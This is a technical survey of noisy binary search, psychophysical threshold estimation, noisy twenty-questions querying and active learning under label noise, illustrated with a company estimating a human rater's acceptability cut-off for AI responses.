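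The proof tracks the logarithm of the probability at the true crossing point, which starts at about −10 on the company's list. A query outside the band raises this logarithm by at least C on average, because the rater is at least as reliable there as the algorithm assumes. The logarithm can't exceed zero, so the search can't keep querying outside the band for much longer than 10/C queries. Queries inside the band may lower the logarithm, but by no more than 5C each on average, so some minimum share of the visits must fall inside the band. The acceptable places form one unbroken stretch, so evenly spaced picks from the sorted record will hit it if they are close enough together.

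For a risk δ of a wrong result, the algorithm needs at most log₂ n / C queries plus smaller terms. On long lists, the largest of these grows with the two-thirds power of log n and the cube root of log(1/δ). The bound for Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms multiplies log n by log(1/δ), so lowering the risk from 5% to 0.1% makes that bound 2.3 times as large. In Gretta and Price's bound, lowering the risk increases only the smaller terms. They also proved that the leading term is the best possible. On the hardest inputs, any method that succeeds with probability 1 − δ must, with nearly that probability, use almost log₂ n / C queries.

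Gretta and Price used their own algorithm to find how many flips each method needed for an 85% success rate. They could do this because a method's success rate rises with the number of flips it is allowed, and each trial run acts as a coin flip that comes up success or failure. The new algorithm beat repetition only on lists of more than about 1,000 coins, so the two methods need roughly the same number of flips on a list the size of the company's. About 28% of the flips went to the later stages, which the theory counts as lower-order. Even if a rater's every answer is much more reliable than ε implies, the algorithm still uses the full 1/ε² flips. Gretta and Price leave a version that adapts to the rater's reliability as an open problem.

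### Repeating a query until the answer is clear

Frazier and colleagues do without a tolerance. They search a continuous line and repeat each query until the answers favour one side clearly enough. After m answers, the test compares the lead of one answer over the other with

√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

and stops when the lead reaches this boundary. If the rater is exactly undecided, the chance that the test ever stops is at most γ. If the rater leans either way, however slightly, the test is certain to stop eventually, and it gives the wrong verdict with probability at most γ/2. Statisticians call it a test of power one.

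With γ = 0.2, every verdict is at least 90% reliable, and the test needs eight answers if they all agree. For the rater in the table, it takes roughly 15 answers at response 340, 50 at 320, 390 at 308, 1,800 at 304 and 39,000 at 301.

Bisection uses only the verdicts, which are reliable everywhere except exactly at the target. The distance to the target therefore shrinks geometrically with the number of points visited, as it does with a constant error rate, but the total number of answers grows much faster. Close to the target, the rater's lean towards the right answer is typically proportional to the distance, so a test at half the distance takes about four times as many answers. If each new point halves the distance, four successive tests take answers in the ratio 1:4:16:64, and the last accounts for about three quarters of the total. Halving the error again roughly quadruples the total,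 so the error falls roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of answers.

The true rate is slightly slower, because the boundary includes a logarithm that prevents false verdicts however long the test runs. Frazier and colleagues proved that the error can be kept to order T^(−1/2 + η) for any η above zero. To get this rate, they estimate the target by averaging the visited points, giving more weight to points where the test ran longer. An older method, stochastic approximation, achieves the full square-root rate by moving the query in the direction each answer indicates, in ever smaller steps. However, it depends on well-chosen step sizes and does not produce a posterior.

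The square-root limit no longer applies if the rater's reliability stays above some fixed level right up to the target. The error then shrinks geometrically with the total number of answers too. Raters might stay this reliable when applying a rule such as "no home addresses", but probably not when applying a rule against rudeness.

Rodriguez and Ludkovski found that the test of power one performs poorly with small budgets. They instead ask a fixed number of times at each point and estimate the rater's reliability there from the answers. This estimate is biased upward near the target. If an undecided rater answers ten times at random, the more common answer will make up 62% of the total on average, so the rater looks more reliable than chance. They also found that drawing the next query at random from the posterior, instead of always using the median, helps keep errors in the estimated reliability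 from building up.

A follow-up, *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (Rodriguez and Ludkovski, 2018), estimates reliability as a smooth function of location, so answers about response 320 help interpret answers about response 325. In the paper's simulations, this located the target more accurately, and the intervals contained the target much more often.

### How psychologists find a threshold

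Researchers in psychophysics, the measurement of perception, have worked with curves like this one for decades. The *psychometric function* gives the proportion of correct answers at each level of a stimulus, such as the difference in pitch between two tones. The *threshold* is the level at which a person reaches a chosen accuracy. Measuring the whole curve accurately may take more than 100 trials at each of at least five levels, according to *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017).

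A *staircase* needs far fewer. In the common two-down, one-up version, the experimenter makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each wrong one. The level settles where the probability of two correct answers in a row is 50%, so the probability that a single answer is correct is √0.5, or 70.7%. The run ends after a set number of reversals, the points where the level changes direction, and the estimate is the average level at those points.

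Short staircases can be badly biased. Witton and colleagues simulated a person with a true threshold of 10 and started each run at 30. The average estimate was 16.8 after 10 reversals, 14.1 after 20 and 10.6 after 100. With a three-down, one-up staircase, the estimate after 20 reversals was 10.3, but reaching it took 146 trials instead of 67.

QUEST (Watson and Pelli, 1983) is close to probabilistic bisection. It keeps a posterior for the threshold and uses it to choose the next level, but it assumes a psychometric function of known shape, so an error on a hard item shifts the posterior less than an error on an easy one. The psi method (Kontsevich and Tyler, 1999) estimates the function's slope as well. It keeps a joint posterior for the threshold and slope, and picks the level that minimizes the expected entropy of that posterior.

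Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, compared three procedures on 70 children aged six to nine and 19 adults. Participants saw two patterns of moving dots and said which was faster. QUEST and a staircase each used 64 adaptive trials, and a fixed batch used 80 trials spread over five levels. Each procedure also included 16 *catch trials* with an obvious difference. The researchers added random shifts to QUEST's choices, partly because too many trials near the threshold can frustrate people. A company that asks its raters only about borderline cases may frustrate them in the same way.

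The study had to exclude 19 of the 89 participants from the threshold analysis, many of them adults who performed too well at the levels tested. For the rest, the researchers fitted a psychometric function to the answers from each procedure. The speed difference needed for 70.7% accuracy was 0.93 degrees per second with QUEST, 1.19 with the staircase and 1.20 with the fixed batch. QUEST's own estimate, the peak of its posterior, was 1.75, nearly twice the value from the curve fitted to the same answers. In simulations, most of this gap came from the slope QUEST assumed.

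### Lapses

If people sometimes stop paying attention, a psychometric function never reaches 100%. *Sit still and pay attention* describes such a *lapse* as a moment when the mind wanders and the person forgets the question or misses the stimulus. The answer then doesn't depend on how easy the item is. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so the error rate never falls below half the lapse rate. Christiano and colleagues included the same minimum error rate in their model of people comparing video clips.

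Lapse rates vary widely. Witton and colleagues report that trained adults rarely reach 5%, while the 350 schoolchildren in one of their earlier studies got 19% of the catch trials wrong. In the study by Manning and colleagues, 52% of participants made no errors on catch trials. Their average threshold was 0.97 degrees per second, compared with 1.37 for the others.

A single early lapse can set the search back by many queries. Suppose the company uses the correct curve for its rater, whose true cut-off is 300, but makes no allowance for lapses. Its first query is about response 512, and the distracted rater accepts it. Under the assumed curve, a rater with a cut-off of 300 would do this about once in 40,000 times. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the chance of acceptance was one half, so the update divides the probability of the true cut-off by about 20,000. A right answer to an evenly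 split query can at most double that probability, so the search needs at least 15 right answers to restore it to its starting value.

If the company's model instead includes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, the same lapse divides the probability by only ten, and four right answers can make up for it. Late in a search, a lapse hardly matters even without this allowance, because the queries are close to the cut-off, where the chance of a wrong answer in the model is almost half.

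Wichmann and Hill's 2001 remedy is to estimate the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve when fitting the answers. In Manning and colleagues' simulations, a lapse rate of 25% raised the fitted thresholds by about 0.2 to 0.3 degrees per second, from a true value of 0.97. Lapses distorted QUEST's running estimate much more. At a lapse rate of 40%, it was 2.57 above the threshold fitted to the same answers. Fitting the whole curve afterwards helped even when the researchers fixed the lapse rate at zero, so part of the benefit comes from not relying on the running estimate.

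Inattention can look like poor judgment. When Witton and colleagues simulated people with identical true thresholds, groups of only 15 were enough to produce a statistically significant difference in estimated thresholds between those who never lapsed and those who lapsed on 10% of trials. A company measuring how small a difference in quality its raters can detect could likewise mistake lapses for poor judgment. Catch trials can reveal which raters lapse most, although Witton and colleagues caution that an obvious item among hard ones may itself catch a person's attention.

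## Twenty questions with noise and the choice of the most informative question

In bisection, the company asks only which side of a point the cut-off lies on. It could instead ask any yes-or-no question, as in a game of twenty questions, such as whether the cut-off lies between 200 and 400 or whether its number is odd. Each question picks out a set of positions, and the rater says whether the cut-off is in that set.

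In *Twenty Questions with Noise*, Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) worked out which sets to ask about when answers may be wrong, with the aim of minimizing expected entropy after a fixed number of queries, N. They assumed that the probability of each answer depends only on whether the target is in the set, not on the set's shape or on earlier questions and answers.

The query that lowers expected entropy the most asks whether the target lies in a set with a particular posterior probability, which is one half if a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally likely. Such a query always lowers expected entropy by the capacity, C, so N of them lower it by NC. A questioner who considers only the next answer does as well as one who plans all N queries together. This is unusual, because looking one step ahead is normally an approximation used when full planning takes too much computation.

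### Why looking one step ahead is enough

When both kinds of error have the same probability p, the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the posterior gives the set a probability of u. The rater then says yes with probability

q = u(1 − p) + (1 − u)p.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the company learns as much about the target from the answer, on average, as it would learn about the answer from the target. Knowing the target would reduce the company's uncertainty about the answer from H(q) to H(p), as in the capacity bound, so the expected drop in entropy is H(q) − H(p). H(q) is at most 1, and equals 1 only when q and u are both one half. A query therefore removes at most 1 − H(p) bits on average, and every even split achieves this maximum.

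The total expected drop in entropy over N queries is the sum of the expected drops from each query. Each is at most C, whatever the earlier answers were, so no plan can achieve an expected total above NC. Splitting evenly every time achieves NC. Planning ahead can't improve on this, because asking a poor query now can't make a later one reduce entropy by more than C.

Raters' errors are often asymmetric. Suppose a rater never objects to an acceptable response but overlooks half of the unacceptable ones. An objection then proves that the response is unacceptable, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is acceptable. Jedynak and colleagues give a formula for this case, which implies that the company should ask about a response with a 40% chance of being unacceptable, so that the rater objects 20% of the time. This query yields 0.322 bits of information on average, compared with 0.311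 for the median response, which has a 50% chance of being unacceptable. The company therefore loses little by ignoring the asymmetry when it chooses queries, as long as it updates with the correct error rates.

### Low entropy and large errors

By the theorem, all even splits are equally informative, so at the start of the search "Is the number odd?" is exactly as informative as "Is it above 512?". Jedynak and colleagues use this to construct a batch of questions that is as good as bisection by their measure. For the company's list, the batch asks once about each digit of the cut-off, written as a ten-digit binary number. At p = 0.1, this reduces the entropy from 10 bits to 4.69, and no other ten queries can achieve a lower expected entropy. The entropy also falls more steadily than with bisection, where an unexpected answer can raise it.

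However, the answer about the first digit is wrong 10% of the time, and no later query can correct it. Chung, Sadler and colleagues (2016), in *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem*, point out that the error of this batch never shrinks to zero, however many finer digits the questioner adds. On the company's list, the root-mean-square error is about 177 places. Chung and colleagues also proved that, among all even splits, a query at the median brings the largest expected reduction in variance at the next step, which is a reason to prefer bisection that the entropy measure cannot provide.

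Sometimes even the median is the wrong place to ask. Suppose answers from a rater who never errs have narrowed the cut-off to 100, 101, 102, 103 or 900, each with probability 20%. The company can ask one more question and must then name a number.

| Query | Split | Information | Average error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above 101?" | 40 to 60 | 0.97 bits | 160 places |
| "Above 500?" | 80 to 20 | 0.72 bits | 0.8 places |

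The less informative query resolves the only uncertainty that matters, while 900 remains possible alongside 102 and 103 if the answer to the more informative query is yes.

The ten-digit batch is a good choice for a different task, studied by Jedynak and colleagues. After the noisy answers, the questioner can check candidates one at a time without error, starting with the most probable. They apply this to finding an object in an image, where each exact check covers a small patch. By their formula, ten noisy answers at p = 0.1 cut the average number of exact checks on a list of 1,024 from about 512 to 20. It doesn't matter here that the wrong candidates are far from the right one, because every check takes the same effort.

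Entropy has another weakness when the target has more than one part. Suppose the company wants a cut-off for rudeness and another for medical risk, each on its own list of 1,024. Finding one exactly and learning nothing about the other removes 10 of the 20 bits of entropy. Narrowing each to 32 positions also removes 10 bits, and would usually be more useful. Jedynak and colleagues therefore minimise the larger of the two entropies. Their method picks a list at random for each query, with a higher probability of picking the list where answers are less reliable. With error rates of 0.1 for rudeness and 0.3 for medical risk, about 82% of the queries should concern medical risk.

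### Queries that people find harder to answer

No rater could say whether their own cut-off has an odd number. The theorem assumes that they could, and with the same error rate as for any other query. If reliability varies, the expected gain from a query becomes

H(q) − u H(p₁) − (1 − u) H(p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the error rates for that query when the target is inside and outside the set. An easy query with an uneven split can then beat a confusing one with an even split. With a 20 to 80 split and an error rate of 0.05, the gain is 0.49 bits. An even split with an error rate of 0.15 gives only 0.39.

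The proof that one step is enough also fails, because it assumes that the same maximum gain is available at every step. The maximum gain now depends on which queries are still useful. A query with no immediate value may even be useful later. For example, a catch trial gives no information about the cut-off, but it helps to show whether the rater is paying attention.

Kim and Chung (2020), in *Binary Classification with XOR Queries*, studied a case in which harder queries carry more information. Instead of locating a cut-off, the questioner wants to label m separate items as acceptable or unacceptable. A query shows a rater d of them and asks whether the number of unacceptable ones is even or odd. The questioner fixes the whole batch in advance and chooses the items at random. If every rater has the same error rate p_d on queries of size d, and m is large, the number of queries needed is about

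m ln m / (d(√(1 − p_d) − √p_d)²).

If p_d did not depend on d, one query about three items could replace three single-item queries. In practice, the three-item query will be harder to answer. With a 10% error rate on single items, three-item queries reduce the total number needed as long as their error rate stays below 25%. A rater who judges each of the three items with a 10% error rate and then counts will get the final answer wrong 24.4% of the time, just under that limit. The company would save about 5% of its queries, but the rater would have to read almost three times as many responses.

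Kim and Chung also tried their method on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and report that larger queries reduced the number needed despite the additional errors. But if the company pays raters by the hour, its cost depends on the total time they spend answering rather than the number of queries.

### Information per minute

Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero (2013), in *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization*, add costs to the theory. Their questioner has several raters with different error rates and different prices, and can ask one at a time. If the price does not depend on the query, the best choice is the rater with the highest value of

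capacity − γ × cost,

and the best query for that rater is still an even split. The constant γ is the amount of information the company would give up to save one unit of cost.

The same rule can be used to choose how carefully one rater should read. Suppose the rater can judge a response at a glance, at normal speed or very carefully, with the times and error rates below.

| Way of reading | Time | Error rate | Bits per answer | Bits per minute |
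|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | 5 seconds | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Normal | 20 seconds | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Careful | 60 seconds | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.9 |

Careful reading is best for a company that can ask only a fixed number of queries, but normal reading is best for one with a fixed number of hours, because it gives nearly twice as much information per minute as either alternative. Setting γ to 1.6 bits per minute also favors normal reading. The comparison depends on how fast errors fall as reading time rises, which the company would have to measure for its own raters. It also has the weaknesses of entropy as a measure, so time spent learning an irrelevant digit still counts as productive.

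Tsiligkaridis and colleagues also model a person who works alongside a machine. Their example is a chemist and a robot looking for the peak that identifies a toxin in a spectrum. The robot can place a peak precisely but confuses true peaks with false ones, and the chemist has the opposite strengths. The robot has a constant error rate. The chemist's error rate is

½ − min(δ, μ × distance^(κ − 1)),

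where the distance is from the current estimate to the target, as a share of the whole range. Far from the target the error rate is ½ − δ, and it rises to one half as the search closes in. The constant κ controls how soon this happens. The theory predicts that the person is most useful in the early rounds and that the value of their answers eventually falls to zero.

In simulations, a person and a machine together located the target more accurately than two machines across a wide range of query counts. These settings favored the person, though. The machine erred 40% of the time, and the person had δ = 0.4, μ = 0.45 and κ = 1.1. By the formula, this person errs only 27% of the time when the query is one thousandth of the range from the target, and does worse than the machine only within about three ten-millionths of the range from the target. The simulations also included κ = 2, for which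 the person errs 45.5% of the time even at a tenth of the range. A company would need to know which of these two cases its raters resemble before planning to give the last queries to a machine.

### Asking in turn or all at once

Adaptive querying has no advantage if the error rate is constant, questions can ask about any set, and the aim is low expected entropy. The company can write down the ten digit questions before the first answer arrives. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues proved a similar result for several raters with known error rates. Asking the raters in turn, with an update after each answer, reduces expected entropy by the same amount as asking them all at once. This amount is the sum of their capacities. With two raters, for example, the company could ask one whether the cut-off lies between 129 and 640, and the other whether it lies between 385 and 896. Each of the four possible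 pairs of correct answers fits 256 positions.

Adaptive querying is more efficient than asking queries in a batch if raters can answer only "above or below" queries. Two such queries asked together divide the list into at most three stretches, so even perfect answers yield no more than 1.58 bits, compared with up to 2 bits when the second query is chosen after the first answer. This is probably the most important case for human raters, because the sets that make a batch efficient tend to be impossible to hold in mind.

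Adaptive querying also helps when the size of the error matters. Chung and colleagues describe a batch of questions as an error-correcting code sent without feedback, and adaptive querying as a code with feedback. A simple batch can protect the important digits by repeating them more often, and the mean squared error then shrinks exponentially in √N, where N is the number of questions. With a version of bisection, it shrinks exponentially in N. Chung and colleagues designed a batch that also achieves exponential decline in N, but it requires questions about sets made of many separate intervals.

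The company has another reason to adapt when error rates are unknown, since it can learn which raters are reliable and send later queries to them. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues showed that bisection is no longer optimal when the aim is to learn the target and the error rates together. Suppose the company gives equal probability to a low cut-off with an error rate of 0.1 and a high cut-off with an error rate of 0.4. A query at the median, between the low and high positions, will get the answer "above" only 35% of the time. A somewhat lower query would make the two answers equally likely and give the company more information.

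### From a cut-off to a set of preferences

A cut-off is a single number, but a company often wants a rule that scores whole responses. In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) describe each item by a list of features and assume that a person's liking for it is a weighted sum of them. The goal is to learn the weights. If the only features are accuracy and brevity, and the rater values both, a choice between a more accurate response and a shorter one shows whether the ratio of the two weights is above or below some value, so the search is again along a line. With more features, each pair of items defines a plane that divides the possible weights, and the rater's choice indicates which side the rater's weights are on.

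If people err at the same rate on every pair, the earlier proof applies almost unchanged. The company should offer two items that it thinks the rater is equally likely to choose, and choosing each question by looking only one step ahead is optimal. Pallone and colleagues proved that such a pair always exists if the company can invent items. With a fixed collection, it must use the pair whose chances of being chosen are closest to equal.

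Offering more than two items at once also seems better in theory. Suppose a rater gives a considered answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. A choice between two items then carries up to 0.39 bits, and a choice among three up to 0.66. But a third item takes longer to read and may make the rater less careful. If it lowers the share of considered answers from 70% to below about 54%, the three-item query carries less information than the two-item one. Pallone and colleagues warn against using an entropy rule to set the number of options, because more options always look better under a model that ignores this effect.

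They also tested whether low entropy leads to good predictions. Using 13,108 physics papers as items and simulated readers, they compared the entropy rule with one that directly minimises the chance of mispredicting the reader's next choice between two papers. The two rules reduced entropy and prediction error about equally well. The entropy rule needs far less computation, so it could consider 149 papers with the computation the direct rule needs for 15. With high noise, choices between two papers led to better predictions than choices among three, from which the simulated questioner learned nothing. The agreement between the two rules is encouraging, but it comes from simulations, and their theorem linking entropy to prediction error does not constrain the error when the prediction concerns only two items.

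Under the Bradley–Terry model, where the error rate differs from pair to pair, the predicted answer can be 50/50 for two different reasons. The company may know that the rater is indifferent, in which case the answer carries no information. Or it may think that the rater strongly prefers one item but not know which one. If the score difference is equally likely to be +3 or −3, for example, the answer carries 0.72 bits. A rule that chooses pairs only by how close the predicted answer is to 50/50 can't distinguish between these cases.

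*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) builds this distinction into the choice of queries. It places items and the person on a map where similar items are close together, and assumes that people tend to choose the item nearer to them. One of its rules selects pairs whose answer is hard to predict and whose dividing plane, midway between the two items, cuts across the direction in which the company is most uncertain about the person's position. A faster rule also selects planes that cut across this direction, but prefers those that pass close to the average of the posterior instead of calculating how hard each answer is to predict. Both rules approximate the full calculation of expected information, which is slow when there are many pairs.

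They tested the rules on a map of 10,000 foods, built from 958,479 human judgments of similarity, with simulated people answering 80 queries each. Both rules came close to the full calculation and clearly beat random pairs. Random pairs beat two earlier adaptive methods that ignored errors when choosing queries. The random-pair method used a posterior that allowed for errors, so a company may gain more from interpreting noisy answers well than from choosing its queries well. When the simulated people erred in a different way from the model, every method did worse but their ranking stayed the same.

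Canal and colleagues also show that the typical error in estimating a person's position on a map with d dimensions can at best halve once every d queries, even if every answer is correct. On a four-dimensional map, each halving therefore takes at least four queries. A scoring rule with hundreds of independent features would take far more queries to learn unless the company already knew a good deal about what people tend to like.

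### Surveys that adapt to each person

Market researchers also choose questions adaptively. In *conjoint analysis*, they show people small sets of products and infer from their choices which features matter most. Pallone and colleagues recount that earlier adaptive versions picked each new set by a geometric rule of thumb, and later ones added a probability model for uncertain answers.

Researchers can measure the error of every estimate in a simulation because they set the true preferences themselves. A real person's true preferences are unknown, so survey researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the estimates are stable when the same person answers again.

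Stability is weaker evidence than it seems, since a participant who misreads a type of question in the same way each time will also give stable answers. If participants receive what they choose, someone who understands the method could also answer untruthfully to get more generous offers later.

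## Active learning from labels that may be wrong

*Active learning* uses adaptive queries to find a rule for labelling new items. The rule may depend on several features, such as how rude a response is and how much medical risk it carries. The learner starts with a *class* of candidate rules and a large supply of unlabelled items, chooses which items the rater should label, and then picks one rule. The cut-offs on the company's list form a simple class of 1,024 rules, each of the form "reject everything from response i onwards".

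### Generalized binary search

*Generalized binary search* removes binary search's need for an ordered list. It keeps every rule that agrees with all the answers so far and asks about the item that splits those rules most evenly. When the rules are cut-offs on an ordered list, this is ordinary binary search.

Its speed depends on the class of rules. Suppose the company has 1,024 rules that each reject exactly one response, a different one for each rule. Each query separates one rule from the others, so the search may take 1,023 queries, compared with ten for cut-offs. No other method can guarantee fewer for this class.

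A single wrong answer still removes the true rule permanently. Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* avoids this by weighting the rules and updating the weights as in probabilistic bisection, with an assumed error rate, a. The next query is the item on which the weighted vote of the rules is closest to a tie.

As in bisection, queries yield less information once a single candidate rule holds most of the weight. Nowak's algorithm therefore looks for two *neighbouring* groups of items, which only one rule classifies differently. If the weighted vote strongly favours rejection in one group and acceptance in the other, the algorithm picks one of the two groups at random and queries an item from it. For example, if the cut-off at 300 holds 90% of the weight, the neighbours are responses 299 and 300, and a query about either one tests the leading rule directly.

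The guarantee depends on two geometric conditions.

1. A chain of neighbours must connect every group of items to every other group. Nowak calls such a class "neighborly".
2. Some mix of items must exist on which every rule accepts and rejects in fairly equal proportions. The constant c* is the largest imbalance that remains under the best mix, and it has to be well below 1.

Cut-offs meet both conditions. The list is the chain, and c* = 0 for a mix of response 1,024 and a harmless greeting, because every rule rejects the first and accepts the second. The rules that each reject one response also form a chain if the company adds the greeting. But in any mix, at least one of these rules rejects no more than 1/1,024 of the items, so c* is at least 0.998 and the guarantee is almost useless.

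Nowak proved that both conditions hold for linear rules, which add up weighted features and reject a response if the total passes a limit. This assumes that the company can ask about any combination of features. A fixed collection of responses will lack some combinations, and the chain may break. If the conditions hold and no error rate exceeds p, the chance that the leading linear rule is wrong after m queries is at most

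(number of rules) × (1 − λ)^m, where λ = ¼(1 − a(1 − p)/(1 − a) − p(1 − a)/a).

With p = 0.1 and a = 0.25, λ is 0.1. Reducing the risk to 5% then takes 95 queries for 1,024 rules and only 160 for a million.

As in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, λ is zero if a equals p, so the learner must assume more noise than there is. This is because the proof tracks the odds against the true rule, which change roughly in proportion to the reciprocal of that rule's weight. Suppose p = 0.1 and a query splits the weight evenly. With a = 0.1, a right answer multiplies the reciprocal by 0.56 and a wrong one multiplies it by 5. The average is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5, or 1, so the proof shows no progress. With a = 0.25, the factors are 0.67 and 2, and the average is 0.8. Rare runs of wrong answers dominate the average, and a higher assumed error rate limits how much they raise it.

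### Four kinds of noise

Theorists distinguish four conditions on the wrong answers, and the number of queries needed depends heavily on which one holds. For each condition, suppose the best cut-off is 300.

- *Uniform random flips*: every answer is wrong with the same probability p. With p = 0.2, the rater rejects response 301 exactly as often as response 900, 80% of the time.
- *Bounded noise*, or Massart noise: the error rate may vary between items but never exceeds some limit p_max below one half. The rater may be right 99% of the time about response 900 and 80% of the time about response 301. The chance of rejection still has to jump at the cut-off, here from at most 20% to at least 80%.
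- *Tsybakov noise*: the error rate may rise all the way to one half, but few items may come close to it. For every margin γ, the share of items with an error rate of at least ½ − γ is at most cγ^k, where c and k are positive constants. The rater whose chance of rejection rises gradually, with a score that grows by one every 20 places, fits this condition with k = 1. Nine responses have an error rate above 45%, and 17 have one above 40%, so doubling the margin roughly doubles the number of items.
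- *Agnostic noise*: the best rule in the class disagrees with the rater's answers at most a share ν of the time, and nothing else is certain. Suppose the rater rejects everything from response 300 onwards except responses 500 to 560, which give medical advice that the rater considers sound. The rater never wavers, but no cut-off reproduces these verdicts. The best one gets 61 responses wrong, so ν is about 6%.

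Under the first three conditions, the best rule agrees with the rater's more frequent answer on every item. Under agnostic noise, it may disagree on some items, and a search can then end with a much worse rule. Ordinary binary search would query response 512, get the answer "acceptable", and finish with a cut-off of 561. That rule gets 200 responses wrong, compared with 61 for the best rule, and repeating the queries would not help because the rater would give the same answers.

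Nowak describes a safeguard for this case. The company uses a third of its queries for noisy generalized binary search and a third to label a random sample, then picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on that sample. It uses the rest on random items about which the two rules disagree, and keeps the rule that makes fewer mistakes on them. In the example, these items would lie mostly between 300 and 560, where the rater rejects 200 responses and accepts 61, so the company would keep the cut-off near 300. With n queries in total, the final rule's error rate exceeds that of the better candidate by at most √(3/n) on average. This is 10 percentage points for 300 queries and about 3 for 3,000.

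### The number of queries under each condition

The usual measure of success is *excess error*, ε, the amount by which the learned rule's error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, worked out how many queries the best possible algorithm needs in the worst case and compared this with *passive learning*, in which the rater labels a random sample. The results for cut-offs, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors, are as follows.

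| Noise | Chosen queries | Random sample | Chosen queries if ε falls to a tenth | Random sample if ε falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | log(1/ε) | 1/ε | a fixed number more | 10 times as many |
| Uniform flips or bounded noise | log(1/ε)/(1 − 2p_max)² | 1/((1 − 2p_max)ε) | a fixed number more | 10 times as many |
| Tsybakov noise | 1/ε^(2/(1 + k)) | 1/ε^((2 + k)/(1 + k)) | 10 times as many (k = 1) | 32 times as many (k = 1) |
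| Agnostic noise, fixed ν | ν²/ε² | ν/ε² | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |

Without noise, labelling n randomly chosen items leaves a gap of about 1/n of the list around the cut-off, so halving the error takes twice as many labels. If the learner chooses each query based on earlier answers, one more label is enough to halve the error. This exponential saving remains under uniform flips and bounded noise, although each answer provides less information.

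Under Tsybakov noise, active querying reduces the number of answers needed by only a polynomial factor. For the rater with k = 1, a slightly misplaced cut-off affects few responses, and the rater is nearly undecided about those. Placing it at 320 instead of 300 adds 0.47 percentage points of error, and placing it at 310 adds 0.12, so the excess error ε grows with the square of the distance Δ from the correct cut-off. Detecting which way the rater leans at distance Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² answers, or 1/ε, when the queries are made there. Only a share Δ of a random sample falls that close to the cut-off, so random sampling needs 1/Δ times as many answers, or on the order of 1/ε^1.5.

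In 2006 and 2008, Rui Castro and Robert Nowak studied noise that rises toward the boundary. According to *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022), Castro and Nowak proved that the number of queries must grow as a power of 1/ε under Tsybakov noise, which rules out an exponential saving in general. They also gave a nearly optimal search, but it requires knowing in advance how fast the noise rises.

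Under agnostic noise with a fixed ν, choosing queries still saves only a constant factor. Suppose two cut-offs disagree about 10% of responses, and the rater favours one verdict on these by only 55 to 45. Choosing the wrong cut-off adds one percentage point of error, and detecting such a small preference takes about 400 answers. A company that chooses its queries can ask all 400 about the disputed responses, while a random sample must contain 4,000 responses to include 400 disputed ones. For an excess error of half a point, both numbers quadruple, and the saving remains a factor of ten at any accuracy.

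### Rules with more than one feature

The exponential saving can also be lost when nobody makes mistakes. Hanneke and Yang explain this with the *star number* of a class of rules. It is the size of the largest set of responses for which some base rule has a 'rival' for each response, meaning another rule in the class that disagrees with the base rule on that response and no other in the set. For cut-offs the star number is 2, since only the responses on either side of a cut-off can change alone. For rules that reject a band of responses, from i to j, it has no limit. The base rule may accept every response in the set while each rival rejects a different one, so only a query about that response can distinguish the rival from the base rule.

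Linear rules with two or more features also have an unlimited star number. In the worst case, active learning of such a class takes about 1/ε queries without noise or with bounded noise, the same as random sampling. Restricting the class can lower the star number. If every band must cover at least a tenth of the range, for example, it is between 20 and 22. Assumptions about the items can also reduce the number of queries. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, lists algorithms for linear rules that need a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of features, even with bounded noise, if the features follow a suitable bell-shaped distribution.

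Hanneke and Yang's most surprising result is that under Tsybakov noise, choosing queries beats random sampling for every class with a finite *VC dimension* (the largest number of items that the class's rules can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for cut-offs). If k is at most 1, the star number hardly matters, because finding isolated exceptions takes about 1/ε queries and averaging out the noise already takes at least that many. Hanneke and Yang left open whether choosing queries helps under agnostic noise when the star number is unlimited.

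### Items that nobody can label

Suppose a third of the company's responses are in a language the rater can't read, and the rater labels these by guessing. Any rule will be wrong on about half of them, so how it labels them doesn't affect its excess error. But a learner that always queries where it is uncertain will keep returning to these responses, because more answers won't resolve the uncertainty. This behavior is called *noise-seeking*.

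Zhu and Nowak proved that any learner that requests a label whenever it cannot yet tell whether the true probability differs from one half can use its labels inefficiently. For any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which such a learner's expected excess error is at least on the order of 1/B, while Zhu and Nowak's own algorithm gets below a much smaller target. Selection rules that pick pairs only because the predicted answer is close to 50/50 have the same flaw. A search for a cut-off has a milder form of it when most of the answers it collects are about items close to the cut-off.

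Hanneke and Yang's algorithm avoids the problem by giving up on an item that has used too many queries. Giving up on an item whose label is nearly a coin flip barely raises the error rate, since both verdicts are wrong almost equally often. In their model a repeated question always gets the same answer, so the algorithm queries similar items instead and takes the majority answer.

### Rules that abstain

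Zhu and Nowak let the learned rule decline to answer. An abstention counts as ½ − γ of a mistake, slightly less than the expected error of a coin flip. For each item, the learner keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability of rejection. It requests a label only if ½ lies between the limits and at least one limit is more than γ from ½. Once both limits are within γ of ½, the rule abstains and the learner stops asking about the item.

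The number of queries then grows only as a power of log(1/ε), whatever the noise. It is also proportional to 1/γ² and to measures of the class's complexity. The method assumes that some function in the class gives the true probability of rejection to within ε for every item.

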